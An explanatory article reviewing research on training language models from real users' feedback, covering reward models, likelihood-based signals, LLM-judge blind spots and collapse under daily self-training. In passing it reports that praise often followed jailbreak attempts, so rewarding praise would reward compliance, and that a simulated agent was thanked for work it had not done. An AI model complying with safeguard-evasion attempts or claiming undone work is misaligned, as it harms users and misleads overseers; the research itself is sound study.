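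They also developed a version for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the summary of the user's tastes picks the best and the worst. This version won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers with a reference model's and the score is corrected for length. It beat all the methods the team compared it with. It doesn't use complaints about particular answers, so the result is weak evidence about the value of corrections.

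The rewriting method raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This is more direct evidence that corrections help, but the users were simulated. They told the model which step of a mathematical solution was wrong, without giving the right answer. In the other experiments, the team kept the real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with a Llama model's, so some complaints may not fit the new answers.

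A developer can also use the reactions to train a reward model. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on real conversations without annotators' comparisons, matched or beat conventional ones, including some with 70 billion. These smaller models did especially well on tests of correctness, perhaps because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Meta's reward model for hearts, by contrast, was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

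A third method needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely the model finds its own answer before and after it has the user's reply. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains. The software adds the complaint to the original request and calculates again how probable each token of that answer is:

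signal = log P(token, given the request and the complaint) − log P(token, given the request alone)

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 60% before the complaint and 5% after it. Its signal is log(0.05 / 0.60) = −2.5, so training makes the comma much less likely. If "YES" itself went from 80% to 95%, its signal is +0.17, and training makes it slightly more likely. The model thus learns to stop after the first word. When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, such as a sum to work out after an email draft, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

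Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 14,000 WildChat conversations. In one run, they used a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback, and in another they picked conversations at random.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
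| Following checkable instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Difficult mathematics and programming | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the model had already been trained extensively, and the data were off-policy because the answers in the conversations came from older OpenAI models. Results were more mixed for a model half the size, which gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on mathematics and programming. The method relies on the model understanding what the user objects to, which may be why the smaller model benefited less consistently. The method also can't distinguish honest corrections from attempts to steer the model towards harmful answers.

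### The case against the signal

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, agree that feedback is common but found it hard to learn from. Praise is a particular problem because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, in both WildChat and the Chatbot Arena conversations. Many praised requests on Chatbot Arena were attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and the users thanked the model when it complied. A company that rewarded all praised answers would also reward the model for complying with these attempts.

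The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, answer each request twice, once with the user's complaint in view and once from scratch. On the Chatbot Arena data, a reward model given only the original request preferred the answer informed by the complaint 19% of the time. When it was also given the complaint, it still preferred that answer only 48% of the time.

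Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind and had GPT-4 grade the results. These are the scores for models trained on WildChat requests that had led to complaints:

| Model and test | Trained on answers from scratch | Trained on answers informed by complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
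| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints improved results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, but worsened them on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. One possible reason is that WildBench users already say what they want, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows their instructions less closely. Suppose a customer asks how to clean canvas shoes and then writes, "Shorter, please." Training on the revised answer teaches the model to be brief with the next customer, who may want every step.

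### A blind spot in the judges

Models did the grading in both of Liu and colleagues' tests. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that this is why feedback looked unhelpful. They distinguish whether a complaint helps a model fix its answer from whether an LLM judge notices.

The researchers began with 500 difficult requests and answers from a strong OpenAI model, and had another model insert errors into the answers. It reversed cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped a name or inverted the logic. In one example, it removed the condition that limited an instruction to deleting inactive accounts, so the instruction would have deleted every account. The model also wrote a complaint that a user might send about each error. To check the results on real feedback, the researchers took 1,000 complaints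 from public collections of conversations.

Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then revised each faulty answer with and without the complaint. A stronger Gemini model judged whether each revision had addressed the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without access to the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not.

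| Errors and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge chose the only revision that fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, large | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, small | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

On the real complaints to the large model, the judge did worse than chance. Across all the real cases, including those where both revisions worked or neither did, it preferred the revisions made without the complaint. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that the complaints made the answers worse.

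When planted errors were the only difference between two answers, the judge preferred the original to the corrupted one at least 96% of the time. But revisions differ in many other ways. A model that doesn't know what is wrong tends to improve the style and layout, and the judge appears to reward that polish. Judges also had more trouble with faults they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 88% of the time if it could fix the fault without help, and 72% if it needed the complaint to do so.

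Detailed complaints were more useful than vague ones. The small model fixed 49% of planted errors without a complaint, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when the complaint named the problem and 81% when the complaint explained the solution. A thumbs down carries about as much information as the vaguest of these complaints, so a company that reduces written corrections to likes and dislikes loses much of their value.

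The study used a model to grade whether each problem had been fixed. This grader checked the revision against the complaint, which favours revisions written to satisfy that complaint. Human annotators agreed with the grader well on planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but poorly on real ones (0.24). A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the grader and the annotator each passed 80% of revisions, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed on only 76%. The rise from 70% to 89% on real complaints is therefore uncertain, and so is the list of cases that the judge supposedly got wrong.

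People didn't check the judge's choices between revisions either. The researchers tried a small human comparison and found that the answers were too long and specialized for annotators to judge reliably. They also tested only revisions, though they expect the same to hold for training. Their findings make the WildBench result on complaints less trustworthy, since GPT-4 gave the scores, but they don't show that Liu and colleagues' tuned models were better than they seemed. The missing complaint in the judge's input can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues' reward model didn't score the informed answers higher even when it was given the complaint. The people who complained could settle much of this by comparing both revisions without knowing which was which.

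### When daily learning goes wrong

Even a small share of misread reactions can do lasting damage if a model keeps learning from them. In *Learning through Discernment* (November 2026), Kongsilp had small Qwen models carry out 30 tasks a day and fine-tuned them each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Most of the experiments took place in a simulated online shop, where a 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find and buy products for simulated users. It initially scored about 13 out of 100 on 50 separate test tasks.

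When the judge had access to the true outcome of each purchase, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts using the user's reaction, the average score over five runs, each lasting a simulated year, peaked at 52 around day 6, was back to 15 by day 14 and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model judge each attempt from only the request and the user's reaction. One version counted politeness as success, giving full marks to an attempt where the shopper received nothing, thanked the model warmly for trying, and left. Such mistakes made three of the five runs collapse after the first night. In those runs, the model almost stopped buying anything and scored 3 or less.

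The next version ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs reached 53 to 60 by day 14. By day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although no more than 10% of the attempts they had learned from were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether this scarcity caused the decline.

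Careful reading can't help when users don't know what happened. In a customer service test, the simulated customers couldn't see the database the agent was changing. They often sincerely thanked the agent for work it hadn't done, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. The rate also fell, to 13%, when the judge knew the outcome, so part of the decline had another cause. Most of the successes in that second case concerned airline bookings, and the model got worse at other kinds of request.

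The experiments used very small models and simulated users, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase. A few bad examples might affect a larger model less. The shoe shop could avoid training on thanks for a refund that never arrives by waiting until it has checked whether the refund went through, or by using thanks only when customers can check the answer on the spot.

### Whose conversations count

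Much of what users say about an answer applies only to them. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort real complaints for their 2026 study, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that would improve the answer for other people with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. The other complaints might still help adapt a model to individual users.

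Companies also need permission to use the conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and Liu and colleagues warn that training on private conversations could leak personal information. WildChat offered people free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Companies that run commercial chatbots set the rules in their terms of service, which change often. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would let users on its consumer plans choose whether it could train on their chats. It would keep the chats of users who agreed for up to five years, and other users' chats for 30 days. At that time, OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out. If someone who had opted out pressed thumbs up or down, OpenAI could still use the whole conversation. Neither company trained on business customers' conversations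 by default.

Under such terms, the training data contain little from people who opt out or who use a chatbot through their employer. Some of those who opt out probably have the most sensitive questions. Short retention periods also make it harder to learn from a user's habits over months. Kongsilp's models are small enough to learn on the user's own device, which would keep the conversations private but prevent a company from checking what each copy had learned.

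Some users are missing from the data even if they consented to the use of their conversations. A user who gives up after one bad answer leaves no complaint, while one who corrects the model ten times supplies ten examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also excluded non-English conversations from both of their studies because their annotators couldn't check them.

The users who remain may have unusual tastes. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarize the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, and 84.5% seemed to want serious, formal answers, while 4.9% wanted casual, humorous ones. Meta AI's users gave most of their heart reactions to warm and encouraging replies. People may want a different tone when working than when chatting, so a model trained on one group's reactions could easily use the wrong tone for the other.
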